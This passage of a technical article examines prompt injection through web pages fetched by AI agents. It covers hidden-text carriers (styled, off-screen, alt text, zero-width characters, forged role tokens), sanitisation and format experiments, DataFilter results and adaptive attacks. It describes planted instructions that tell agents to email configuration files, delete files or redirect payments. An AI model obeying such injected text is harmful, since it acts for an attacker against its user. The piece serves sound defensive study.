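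The isolation also has gaps. Anthropic's phrase "most pages" implies that text from some pages goes directly to the main agent. Outside Claude Code's sandbox, an agent that can run shell commands can also download any page with a general-purpose program such as curl, which puts the raw HTML, including comments, into its main context. An agent has a reason to do this when a site blocks its fetch tool. In Saxton's tests, CNN's server refused a request that identified itself as Claude but returned a normal page to an ordinary request. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs curl, but terminal sessions now start in auto mode, where a classifier makes most such decisions.

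In the terminal, users can press Ctrl+O to see what Claude asked about the page and what answer it received, but this view doesn't show whether the answer is true.

### OpenClaw cleans the page and labels it

OpenClaw's fetch tool makes a plain web request, extracts the main content with Readability and returns Markdown by default. The text goes directly to the agent that called the tool. According to OpenClaw's *Web fetch* documentation, the tool also deliberately excludes text hidden by "recognized inline styles", so it sanitises pages as well as converting them.

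An inline style is written on the element itself, like the `display:none` in the example above, so a tool can check it by reading the element's attributes. But a style sheet can also hide every element of a certain class, and it may be in a separate file that the fetch tool never downloads. A script can hide an element after the page loads, which OpenClaw's tool can't detect because it runs no JavaScript. Some text is hidden only because of its surroundings.

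A tool can't tell from the colour of text alone whether it is hidden. White text is invisible on a white background but readable on a black one, and a style sheet often sets the background for the whole page. A browser has to compute the final styles and layout to draw the page, which let Khodayari and colleagues measure the size of each element and find 851 injected instructions in elements no more than a pixel wide or high. Their figures describe the page as drawn, whichever style rule was responsible, so it is unknown what fraction of the survey's 2,703 hidden instances a tool that checked only inline styles would catch.

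The word "recognized" suggests another limit, which is that someone has to anticipate each hiding method and write a rule for it, with the right exceptions. OpenClaw's documentation describes one such rule in detail. It removes elements that a transform shrinks to nothing along their width or height, but keeps those that are merely smaller and those flattened only along the depth axis, which remain visible. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts in documents, lists methods including matching colours, images stacked on top of text, clipping and zero opacity. It concludes that a detector shouldn't depend on how the text was hidden.

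Deleting more hidden text can also remove legitimate content. Sites hide menus, answers to frequently asked questions and text that fades in as the reader scrolls, until a script reveals them. A tool that runs no scripts receives all of these in their hidden state. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in social-media pages, also mentions that sanitisation may cause a system to retrieve less of the relevant text. Not running scripts has one small benefit, because the tool never receives instructions that a script would have inserted.

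After cleanup, OpenClaw puts the remaining text in a wrapper with markers at each end and a notice that the text comes from an external source. It has treated web content as untrusted by default since version 2026.2.12, released in February. The wrapper also covers the page title, where a site's operator could otherwise place instructions outside the markers, and the tool cuts titles to 256 characters. When a page exceeds the limit of 20,000 characters, OpenClaw can save the rest to a file that the agent may open later, and the file carries the same warning. Even with these precautions, a model can still follow instructions inside the wrapper.

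OpenClaw does enforce one boundary in ordinary code. Many of its users run open-weight models on their own hardware. Special strings mark each message and its role, and some server software accepts these strings even when they come from a web page, so a page could forge a message from the user or the developer. OpenClaw removes the known strings for several model families before the model sees the text. A program can match these strings exactly because they are fixed, unlike the wording of a request. OpenClaw describes this as closing one specific loophole, not as a replacement for permissions and sandboxing.

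The guide also recommends a design close to Claude Code's, in which a reader agent with read-only tools, or none, summarises untrusted content for the main agent. OpenClaw users have to build this themselves. Because OpenClaw's agents can message one another by default, a reader compromised by a page could pass instructions to any other agent unless the user restricts which pairs may communicate.

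If Readability fails on a page, OpenClaw can fall back on an outside service such as Firecrawl, which fetches and converts the page. Firecrawl sells an injection detector that blocks suspicious pages, but Nulty explains that customers have to turn it on and that it works only when they extract structured data as JSON. Plain Markdown pages don't pass through the detector, though someone who reads that Firecrawl detects prompt injection could easily assume that the fallback is safer.

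### A fake page about bins

Earlier sections used Saxton's planted page to show what an extractor keeps. Saxton also used it to test what agents do with the text, running it on 15 September 2026 against the group of agents he uses at home. Five of the page's six instructions were to take an action: write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, or start another agent. The sixth was to say that the subscription was free.

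Extraction dropped the instructions in the comment and the alt text but kept the other four. Saxton then asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new file, task, sent message or extra agent.

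The models can't be credited for all six, because only four reached them. One of those four was the request to say that the subscription was free, so only three of the five requested actions reached a model. Saxton doesn't say which three. The email request, the most dangerous, may have been in the comment and so never reached a model.

Three runs are also too few to establish a low attack success rate. If the attack worked in 63% of runs, it would still fail in all three about 5% of the time. Counting each delivered instruction as a separate attempt gives 12 failures, which by the same standard are consistent with a success rate as high as 22%. The second calculation probably overstates the evidence, because a model that spots one planted instruction is likely to be suspicious of the others on the page. The instructions also had little to do with bins, which made them easier to recognise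 than a fake licence fee in a page of technical documentation. These results come from one practitioner's test of one system with one page.

Given the same page, Turndown by itself would have delivered five of the instructions because it keeps alt text. Readability's visibility check would flag the one-pixel element because it was marked as hidden from screen readers. It would also flag the undisplayed block if its style was inline, but it would miss the white text. Removing hidden text would not affect the visible note to AI assistants, which a tool could only catch by examining its content.

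Saxton was pleased that the models refused but doesn't rely on it. In his words, "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control." He relies instead on a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before each tool call. Once an agent has read a web page, the hook blocks any call that would write, send or execute something until the run ends. Its decision depends only on what the agent has read and what it is trying to do, so the model's arguments can't change the result. The hook slightly delays every tool call, and it doesn't prevent false answers. The planted page never triggered it, because none of the models attempted a forbidden action. Saxton tests the hook separately by replaying tool calls through it, and repeats the tests whenever he changes his settings.

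## Two experiments on page format: removing hidden text and flattening a page to plain text

Saxton's test showed which planted instructions one extractor passes on, but three runs are too few to show much about how often a model follows the instructions it receives. Two larger experiments measured this for different ways of preparing a page. When Haoze Guo and Ziqi Wei of the University of Wisconsin–Madison deleted hidden text before the model read a page, attacks succeeded about half as often. Khodayari and colleagues converted pages to plain text without checking whether any of it was hidden, and models followed injected instructions more often than when they read the original HTML.

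### A benchmark of social-media pages

In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei describe OpenRAG-Soc, their benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system stores passages from many documents in an index. When a user asks a question, the system searches the index and puts the best matches into the model's context, and the model answers from them. An agent with a fetch tool picks a page by its address instead, but in both cases the model reads text written by strangers after software has processed it.

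The benchmark has 6,200 pages in the style of social media. They use five carriers for the injected instructions: text hidden by styling, text positioned off-screen, image alt text, accessibility labels, and invisible zero-width characters. Each page has a control counterpart, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the search. They assumed that the attacker controls some of the indexed pages and knows the carriers, but can't see the system's prompt or the model's weights.

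The test system splits pages into overlapping passages and by default retrieves the five that best match the question. One of four models then writes the answer: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 14B (8B means 8 billion parameters). The prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions in the retrieved text, to answer only the user's question and to cite the passages that support each claim. Guo and Wei report using this prompt in every setting, including the undefended system.

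Three defences were tested, two of which change the text the model reads. Sanitisation removes hidden text and leaves visible text alone. Unicode normalisation converts variant characters to a standard form and strips invisible ones. The third defence, a citation rule, constrains the model's answer by requiring every sentence to cite a retrieved passage, and the system regenerates any sentence that doesn't.

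An automatic detector used pattern checks and a small classifier to determine whether each answer followed the injected instruction. The table shows the attack success rate for each carrier. The average weights all five carriers equally.

| Carrier | Pages | No defence | Sanitisation | Normalisation | All defences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text hidden by styling | 1,330 | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
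| Off-screen text | 1,280 | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 1,280 | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 980 | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 1,330 | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

### Why each defence works on some carriers only

Sanitisation cut the success rate by about two thirds for text that styling hid or moved off-screen, and by 60% for alt text. It made almost no difference to the other two carriers.

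A sanitiser leaves zero-width characters in a visible paragraph because they are part of its text. Normalisation works on individual characters, and it cut the rate for this carrier from 23.2% to 7.8% while barely affecting the others. The drop is probably this large because the zero-width characters carried the instruction themselves in many of these pages. If they had only been scattered through a readable sentence, deleting them would have left the sentence intact for the model to follow. Guo and Wei don't describe how they encoded the instruction.

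Accessibility labels are a different case because they are attributes, which a sanitiser can delete, but people who use screen readers need them. Guo and Wei cite the DOMPurify library as their sanitiser, and it allows these labels by default, which would explain why the rate fell only from 9.6% to 9.3%. The starting rate was also much lower than for the other carriers, possibly because fewer labels survived when pages were split into passages.

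Guo and Wei give no success rate for sanitisation and normalisation together. If neither step interferes with the other, a reasonable guess is about 10%, the average of the lower of the two rates for each carrier. The further fall to 4.7% would then come from the citation rule. The results for accessibility labels support this, since neither cleaning step moved their rate by more than 0.3 percentage points, yet it fell to 5.1% with all three defences on. The attack success rate for a fetch tool that only cleans its pages should therefore be closer to 10% than to 4.7% on this benchmark.

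*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports a similar result for job applications. Keeping only the text a browser would display cut attack success from 100% to 33%, but the experiment used a simple program in place of a language model.

### What gets past all three defences

Guo and Wei sorted the attacks that still succeeded into three groups. Visible instructions in the body of the page made up 49%. Another 31% used zero-width or look-alike characters inside code blocks, where the normaliser can miss them because code formatting preserves the original characters. In the remaining 20%, the user's question resembled the injected task, so the instruction looked less like a change of subject.

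Both cleaning steps leave visible instructions in place. Sanitisation deliberately keeps visible text, and converting text to standard form doesn't change an instruction already written in ordinary letters. Only the citation rule affects these instructions, and it cut their success rate by 78%. It works best when the injected instruction asks for something unrelated to the page. In one example, a user asked how to do something, and the alt text contained an instruction to delete all files. The model declined that instruction and quoted the relevant steps from the visible text.

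The citation rule is probably much weaker against a false statement. If someone plants a sentence on Saxton's page claiming that the bin subscription is free, a model can repeat the claim, cite the sentence and satisfy the rule. Guo and Wei report that 88% of the output in these runs matched the cited passages, but this doesn't measure whether those passages were true.

The 49% also depends on which pages were tested. Guo and Wei labelled 3,090 of their 6,200 pages as visible variants, but did not explain what a visible variant of a hidden carrier looks like. In the survey of 1.2 billion addresses, visible instructions were a small fraction of the total. The same defences would leave fewer visible instructions behind with that mix, and might leave more with the mix in Unit 42's collection of malicious pages.

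### Adapted instructions on real pages

Guo and Wei repeated the test on 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and technical forums, taking at most 105 from any one domain. They first used their original instructions, then adaptive ones from a red team (people who attack a system to test it).

| Defence | Original instructions | Adapted instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 22.7% | 28.9% |
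| Normalisation | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| Sanitisation | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All defences | 4.3% | 5.4% |

Adapting the instructions added 1.1 percentage points to the attacker's success rate with all defences on, and 6.2 points against the undefended system. Both are increases of about a quarter over the starting rates, so adaptation helped the attacker proportionally about as much in each case. The defended system was safer because its starting rate was lower.

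Guo and Wei also tested a fairly mild form of adaptation. They leave attackers who know the system's prompt to future work, and they don't describe anyone repeatedly revising an instruction until it got through. Attacks that CAISI helped develop against one agent worked far better than existing ones, so the 5.4% is weak evidence about how a determined attacker would do.

### What the defences cost

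Sanitisation added 31 milliseconds, or 3.1%, to a typical query of about one second. For the slowest queries (the 95th percentile) it added 154 milliseconds, or 7.4%. Normalisation added about 5 milliseconds. Guo and Wei don't give the delay from the citation rule, which could be larger because the system has to generate some sentences more than once.

Cleaning also removed a little useful text. With sanitisation and normalisation on, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Mean reciprocal rank, a measure of search quality that averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, fell from 0.462 to 0.450 on clean pages. These are small losses for halving the attack success rate, at least on pages where little of the real content is hidden. The losses could be much larger on a site that keeps its answers in collapsed menus.

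Guo and Wei also tried having the model criticise and rewrite its answer. Used on top of all three defences, this cut the injection success rate by another 0.6 points, but it took 70 milliseconds longer and lowered the share of questions answered by 1.1 points. That may not be worthwhile in a system that only answers questions, since the value of the extra step depends on what a successful injection could do.

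### How far to trust the figures

The biggest gap in the four-page paper is that it doesn't say how its sanitiser recognised hidden text. By default, DOMPurify keeps both styling and alt text, so an unmodified copy would have passed on much of what the sanitiser in this experiment stopped. Guo and Wei must have changed its settings or added rules of their own. A developer who installs the same library therefore cannot assume that it will halve the attack success rate.

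The detector's accuracy is also somewhat uncertain. Guo and Wei tested it against human labels. Of the answers it flagged, 92% had followed the instruction, and it caught 89% of all the answers that had. The four counts (498 correct flags, 43 false alarms, 62 misses and 797 correct passes) add up to 1,400 answers, but the paper gives the total as 1,200. Both percentages agree with the four counts, so 1,200 may be a misprint.

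The detector wrongly flagged 43 of the 840 answers that had not followed an instruction, a false alarm rate of about 5%. At that rate, the measured attack success rate would be about 5% even for a perfect defence, close to the result with all three defences on. Many of the false alarms that Guo and Wei examined were cautious remarks about the page, the kind a model might write while refusing an instruction. However, people also scored part of the final results by hand, and this changed the averages by no more than 0.8 percentage points, so false alarms were probably rarer in the main test than in the validation sample. The drop from 24.9% to 13.1% is too large for detector errors to explain, but the differences of less than a point among the carriers in the last column mean very little.

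All four models are old, and three of them are small. The defences ranked in the same order on each model, and passage size changed success rates by at most 2.2 points, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on one setup. Current models probably follow fewer injected instructions even without a defence, which would leave less for cleaning to prevent.

### The same pages in four formats

Khodayari and colleagues removed duplicates from the real injections in their survey, then drew 100 distinct instructions at random. They kept one page for each, so a request copied onto thousands of pages counted only once. They prepared every page as plain text, HTML, a raw response and a browser snapshot. They produced the plain text by stripping the HTML with Beautiful Soup, a Python library. The HTML version kept its scripts and comments.

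They asked 13 models to summarise each page in each format, 5,200 runs in total, and checked every answer by hand. They counted a run as compliant if the model followed the injected instruction instead of writing the summary.

Many runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model's context window. A failed run can't follow an instruction, so formats with more failures look safer than they are. Dividing the compliance rate by the share of runs that finished corrects for this. For HTML, 20.3% of runs failed, so the corrected rate is 1.1% ÷ (1 − 0.203), or about 1.4%.

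| Format | Complied | Failed | Complied, among runs that finished |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Plain text is still clearly the worst and the raw response the best. HTML and snapshots are too close to rank, since each rate comes from only about 14 runs.

The correction assumes that failed runs would have complied at the same rate as the others. Their rate could have been higher, because small models failed most often and were also the most compliant. On plain text, small models complied in 8% of runs, the highest rate of any model class in any format. If the failed runs had complied at that rate, the total would be about 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for raw responses. Both are still below 3.9%, so failed runs alone can't account for the result.

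Small models, defined as those with up to 8 billion parameters, produced 50 of the 81 cases of compliance across all formats. The ten larger or closed models, including the since-superseded GPT-5.4, complied much less often, but the format mattered more for them. Based on the published rates, they complied in about 27 of 1,000 plain-text runs and about 4 of 3,000 runs in the other formats. Stronger models seem to benefit more from seeing the page's structure, and so to lose more of their resistance when a tool removes it.

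The two closed models warned that a page contained an injection in 25% of runs, and small models did so in 5%. In six of the 838 runs with a warning (0.7%), the model followed the instruction anyway, for example by switching to German or adopting the requested style. Models complied in about 2% of the finished runs without a warning. A warning is therefore a fairly good sign that the model ignored the instruction, but developers can't treat it as proof.

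### Fewer instructions arrive, and models follow more of them

The plain-text result is odder than it first appears, because that format should have delivered fewer instructions than HTML did. According to the documentation for Beautiful Soup, its text function returns all the text in a document but generally skips the contents of scripts and style sheets. Its developer says in a discussion on Launchpad, a bug-tracking site, that the function also skips comments by default. It doesn't return attributes or headers. If the researchers used this function in the usual way, instructions in any of those places never reached the models in the plain-text runs.

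Khodayari and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 instructions survived the conversion to plain text. If half did, the compliance rate for the instructions that reached the models would be 7.8% rather than 3.9%. Models complied more often overall on plain text, even though they probably received fewer instructions. In this experiment, dropping comments, scripts and headers reduced compliance less than removing everything else around the hidden text increased it.

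Khodayari and colleagues attribute this harm to lost cues. In HTML, a hidden instruction comes with a style that makes it invisible or a tag that marks it as metadata, and a model can take either as a sign that the text isn't part of the article. Flattening the page to plain text removes the style or tag, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes. HTML is also much longer than plain text, so the instruction makes up a smaller part of what the model reads. Snapshots may have a low rate partly because they omit some text that the browser doesn't display, so the model may not have received the instruction at all. Testing a version of the HTML with only the styling removed would have helped separate these effects.

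Markup doesn't reliably protect a model either. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) planted instructions only in parts of a web page's HTML that visitors don't see. Llama 4 Scout followed them on 29% of pages and the smaller Gemma 9B on 16%. Both models received the HTML and the visible text together, so the test can't compare formats, but it shows that models can follow an instruction even when the surrounding markup shows that it was hidden. These rates are far higher than those of Khodayari and colleagues, perhaps because the instructions, such as one asking for the summary in the voice of a pirate, were easier to combine with the task.

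Of the 63 successful attacks across the two models in this test, 44 used metadata, comments or scripts, most of which a text extractor would have dropped. The other 19 used fully transparent text, which an extractor would have kept while discarding the style that made it transparent.

### Deleting hidden text and flattening it

Flattening a page means removing its tags and styling so that all the remaining text looks alike. Deleting hidden text means finding the parts that a visitor can't see and taking them out. People may describe both as cleaning a page, but they have opposite effects on a hidden instruction. Suppose a page contains this line:

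```html
<p style="opacity:0">A sentence no visitor sees.</p>
```

A model that reads a page's HTML receives a hidden sentence along with the style that hides it. If a tool flattens the page to plain text, the model receives only the sentence. If a tool deletes hidden text and then flattens the page, the model receives neither.

This distinction reconciles the two experiments. Khodayari and colleagues compared the HTML with a flattened page that still contained the hidden sentence, and flattening increased compliance. Guo and Wei compared pages that still had their hidden text with pages from which a sanitiser had deleted it, and attacks succeeded less often after deletion. Neither experiment compared all three versions, so we don't know whether deleting hidden text and then flattening the page is safer than leaving the HTML as it is. It probably is for hidden text, since a model can't follow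 a sentence it never receives, but that depends on how much the sanitiser misses, because flattening removes the cues that might have exposed any hidden text that remains.

The rates are hard to compare. An undefended model in OpenRAG-Soc followed about a quarter of the instructions, while the models in the format experiment followed about 4% on plain text. Guo and Wei chose carriers that commonly survive processing, whereas many of the survey's instructions are crude and some probably never reached the model. The models, tasks and scoring also differed.

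A tool has to look for hidden text before it flattens the page, because flattening removes the styling that distinguishes hidden sentences from visible ones. A filter that receives only the flattened page can use only a sentence's wording to detect an injection. OpenClaw's fetch tool removes hidden text before it returns Markdown, but only text hidden with the styles on its list. A converter that ignores styling, as Turndown does by default, produces output closer to the plain text in the format experiment.

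### From plain text to Markdown

Khodayari and colleagues did not test Markdown, so applying their result to Markdown is an inference. The inference seems sound for text hidden by styling, because Markdown drops the styling just as plain text does.

Markdown keeps some structure that plain text loses, such as headings and link addresses, which might help a model recognise text that doesn't belong. In *MemoPhishAgent* (2026), an agent that detects phishing pages performed about equally well on HTML and Markdown but slightly worse on plain text, perhaps because plain text lacked headings and links. This is some evidence that the structure can help, but detecting a fraudulent page is a different task from resisting an instruction on it. Markdown also loses other signs, such as a suspicious text colour.

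Markdown may therefore fall between plain text and HTML, and closer to plain text when the attacker relies on styling. Passing the full HTML to the model would preserve the cues, but about a fifth of the HTML runs failed, and a long page uses many tokens even when it fits. Deleting hidden text before conversion is more practical for a tool that has to shorten its pages anyway.

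## DataFilter: a model trained to delete injected instructions

A tool that removes hidden text doesn't remove visible instructions. A filter has to detect those by their wording, which is difficult because many legitimate pages, such as recipes, installation guides and checkout pages, consist largely of commands. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to delete injected commands and leave the others.

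DataFilter runs between the fetch tool and the agent's main model. It takes the user's request and the fetched text, then copies the text, leaving out anything it classifies as an injection. The main model receives only this copy. Developers can use the filter with any main model, including commercial ones whose weights they can't modify. Wang and colleagues have released the filter publicly.

A detector that blocks the whole page would be simpler, but the user would lose the rest of the page because of one injected sentence. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares PromptArmor, which also removes injected text, with a detector based on a small model called DeBERTa. Each cut attack success from 17.5% to 7.5%. Utility, the share of tasks the agent completed correctly, was 90% with PromptArmor and 40% with the detector. All the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about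 40 test cases. That is too few to show that the two stop attacks equally well, but the gap in utility is too large to be due to chance.

### Telling a planted command from a wanted one

Wang and colleagues trained an early version of DataFilter that didn't receive the user's request. No attack succeeded against it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, but only because it deleted nearly everything that looked like an instruction. Some of the deleted text was harmless and useful, such as the items in an emailed to-do list.

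Suppose a user asks an agent how to descale a coffee machine. The page answers in four sentences: fill the tank with descaler, run half of it through, wait twenty minutes, and rinse with two tanks of clean water. A fifth sentence tells AI assistants to add the shop's own descaler to the user's basket. Grammar doesn't distinguish the fifth sentence from the others, because all five are commands. But only the first four answer the user's question, and a filter that is given the request can use this difference. It should delete the fifth sentence and return the four steps word for word.

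If the filter deletes the rinsing step, the main model passes on three steps with no sign that one is missing, and the user's next coffee has descaler in it. If the filter keeps the sentence about the basket, the main model reads it as it would without a filter. The attack success rate reflects only missed injections, so a test of a filter that deletes text also has to measure utility.

Wang and colleagues published a real example of each. In one, the user wanted the ingredients for chocolate chip cookies from a file of several recipes, and the filter deleted cooking instructions from the recipe for spaghetti carbonara. This probably did no harm, since the user hadn't asked about carbonara. In the other, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the filter kept an attacker's instruction, added to the bill, to transfer money elsewhere. A request to pay a bill makes instructions about payments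 relevant, so knowing the request helps the filter least when the attacker wants something similar.

### How the researchers built the training examples

The training examples come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with sample answers. About 19,000 of its entries pair an instruction with a passage to apply it to, such as a paragraph to summarise. Wang and colleagues treated the instruction as the user's request and the passage as the fetched data. To simulate an attack, they inserted the instruction and passage from another entry into the first passage. The correct output is the original passage, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

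Each entry produces four examples, or about 76,000 in all. One has no injection, so its correct output is the unchanged passage. The other three each contain an injection in a different style: a bare instruction, an instruction to disregard the earlier request, and a fake answer followed by a new task. The injection goes at the start of the passage in 20% of cases, at the end in 20%, and at a random point in the remaining 60%.

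Early versions sometimes deleted an injection and then made up more text, because the underlying model was originally trained to continue whatever text it was given. The researchers shortened the clean passage in 35% of the attacked examples, sometimes to nothing, to teach the filter to stop where the real text ends. Other early versions repeated their output endlessly, so the researchers added a special end marker for the filter to generate after the last word.

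They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make the correct outputs more probable. For each example, training minimises

L(θ) = −log p_θ(x_clean | u, x)

where *θ* stands for the filter's weights, *u* for the user's request, *x* for the fetched data and *x*_clean for the correct output. The filter generates one token at a time, so this is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of the correct output, where *p* is the probability the filter gave to each token. A token with a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

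On the coffee page, the correct output after the fourth step is the end marker. If the filter is about to copy the sentence about the basket instead, it gives the end marker a low probability and incurs a large loss during training. It also incurs a large loss if it is about to skip the rinsing step.

However, the planted instruction in each training example comes from a random entry, so it almost never relates to the user's request. The filter is therefore trained heavily on deleting sudden changes of subject, but very little on deleting instructions that suit the task.

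### Results in the original tests

Wang and colleagues measured attack success on three benchmarks. SEP adds an unrelated instruction to the end of a short passage, and they used 1,000 of its samples with six styles of attack. InjecAgent has about 1,000 cases in which an agent receives one simulated tool response containing an injection. AgentDojo has 97 tasks that can take several steps, with 949 combinations of task and attack. They used DataFilter to protect OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

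| Test | Protected model | No filter | DataFilter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SEP, range over six attacks | GPT-4o | 4.9–35.9% | 1.4–3.4% |
| SEP, range over six attacks | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3–95.0% | 2.4–4.6% |
| InjecAgent, plain instruction | GPT-4o | 34.4% | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent, emphatic instruction | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.0% |
| InjecAgent, plain instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% | 2.1% |
| InjecAgent, emphatic instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 1.2% |
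| AgentDojo, plain instruction | GPT-4o | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo, instruction to ignore the task | GPT-4o | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| AgentDojo, posing as an important message | GPT-4o | 42.2% | 0.2% |
| AgentDojo, adding details of the user or model | GPT-4o | 42.5% | 0.0% |

With no attack, GPT-4o completed 81.4% of AgentDojo tasks without the filter and 79.4% with it. Under the two strongest attacks, it completed about 46% without the filter and 72% with it. The unfiltered rate was lower because an agent that follows an injection often neglects the user's task. The filter probably did not cause the remaining drop from 79% to 72%, since unfiltered GPT-4o also dropped to 73% under attacks that rarely succeeded.

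On AlpacaEval2, a general test that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, the filter changed the score by no more than 0.3 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 208 of the 805 questions come with data to filter. The filter could not have damaged the answers to the other 597.

None of these tests used real web pages. SEP consists of passages, and InjecAgent of simulated responses from other tools. AgentDojo does include websites, but Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that they are plain text. They also object that the attacker can write in the main text of an innocent person's website, whereas a real outsider would more likely have to buy an advertisement there. The results therefore apply best to pages that a tool has already converted, and they don't show how well the filter handles menus, banners and other clutter left after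 conversion.

Much of AgentDojo's data is in JSON, a structured format that software can't read if a bracket is missing. Wang and colleagues run the filter separately on each piece of text in the structure and then put the pieces back. They suggest doing the same with HTML but didn't test it.

How much a filter adds depends on the model behind it. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) ran fixed attacks on AgentDojo against newer models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 83.1% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and never against Claude Opus 4.7, which leaves a filter almost nothing to prevent on the last two models.

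### What the extra model costs

Wang and colleagues estimated the added expense and delay from published prices and speeds. On AgentDojo, the filter added about $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to a GPT-5.1 task that already took 14 seconds. The delay was about the same with GPT-4o, where it was 17.5% of a three-second task. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, measured similar delays of 0.5 to 0.7 seconds on a single graphics card, with inputs that averaged no more than ten sentences.

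Web pages are much longer than that, and the filter has to write out every word it keeps. The estimate from Wang and colleagues uses the formula

time = calls × delay before the first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second

At an assumed speed of 200 tokens per second, copying an average page of 2,500 tokens would take 12.5 seconds, and copying a 25,000-token documentation page would take about two minutes. Extracting the main content first would reduce these times.

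### Later tests by other researchers

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested DataFilter with its default settings on several existing benchmarks and on 13 datasets to which the researchers added their own injections. The 13 datasets cover question answering, summarisation, search and code. A small model, Qwen3 4B, did the tasks. The table gives results under attack.

| Test | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, DataFilter | Utility, no filter | Utility, DataFilter |
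|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SEP | 72% | 1% | 58% | 98% |
| AgentDojo | 42% | 8% | 52% | 68% |
| AgentDyn | 40% | 3% | 56% | 25% |
| WASP (web pages) | 37% | 27% | 62% | 6% |
| 13 datasets, plain instructions | 56% | 37% | 57% | 51% |

DataFilter again did well on SEP and fairly well on AgentDojo, two of the benchmarks its developers had used. It was much less effective on the 13 datasets, where a language model had written each planted instruction to suit the surrounding text. These instructions promoted a product, for example, or told the model to report that the user's subscription had expired. The weaker result is what one would expect from training examples in which the planted task is nearly always off the subject. (The text of *PIArena* gives DataFilter's attack success on these datasets as 51%, but its table shows that 51% is the utility.)

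The WASP result matters most for fetch tools because the benchmark tests agents that use websites. Geng and colleagues took one page from each of its 84 cases and checked whether the model's output contained the keywords of the correct next action. DataFilter removed so much of what the agent needed that utility fell from 62% to 6%, while attack success fell only from 37% to 27%.

The paper doesn't explain this failure. One possible cause is the form of the user's request. Wang and colleagues warn that the filter performs poorly when it receives a long message containing tool descriptions and policies, and they advise developers to pass it only the short request. A web-browsing agent normally has a long message of that kind. The length of the pages may also have contributed.

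AgentDyn tests how well defenses handle legitimate instructions in third-party text. Li and colleagues built it because most earlier benchmarks contained hardly any such instructions, so a filter could score well by removing every instruction. Each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks requires the agent to follow at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Its websites are in HTML, and attackers can add text to them only through advertisements. DataFilter stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without the filter. The finished filter still deletes too much by the same measure that its early version failed.

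DataFilter also works less well on long texts. *PISanitizer* (2025), a paper about a filter for long texts, describes DataFilter as designed mainly for short ones, and the results from Geng and colleagues are consistent with this. With no attack present, DataFilter reduced utility only from 100% to 99% on questions about short passages, but from 100% to 34% on a task that required finding the right passage in a long document, and from 61% to 21% on a code-completion task. Programming tutorials are long and full of code, so these losses may apply to many of the pages that coding agents read.

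DataFilter does little against false statements, because they contain no instruction for it to delete. When Geng and colleagues planted wrong information in the passages a model used to answer questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time without a filter and 78% with DataFilter.

### A filter that can itself be misled

DataFilter is a language model that reads text an attacker may have written, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection, as is the model it protects. Like a reader model, it can do little harm by itself. If an attacker who controls a whole page defeats the filter, the main model reads what it would have read without it. The filter therefore makes things worse only if the developer relied on it and gave the agent more freedom.

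Wang and colleagues wrote attacks aimed at the filter itself, which succeeded at most 1% of the time. They then used a much stronger automated attack that requires full knowledge of the system and its defences, which they consider unrealistic but useful as a worst case. This attack succeeded every time on AgentDojo without a defence, 83% of the time with DataFilter, and 93% to 99% of the time with the other defences they tested. Wang and colleagues concede that DataFilter may be vulnerable to the most sophisticated attacks. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently strong attacker can get around essentially all the kinds they reviewed.

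Some newer filters delete text without generating any. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules to remove forged conversation turns and text that addresses the agent about its task. One rule matches a benchmark's standard injection template, so a good score on that benchmark would be weak evidence that the filter stops attacks written differently.

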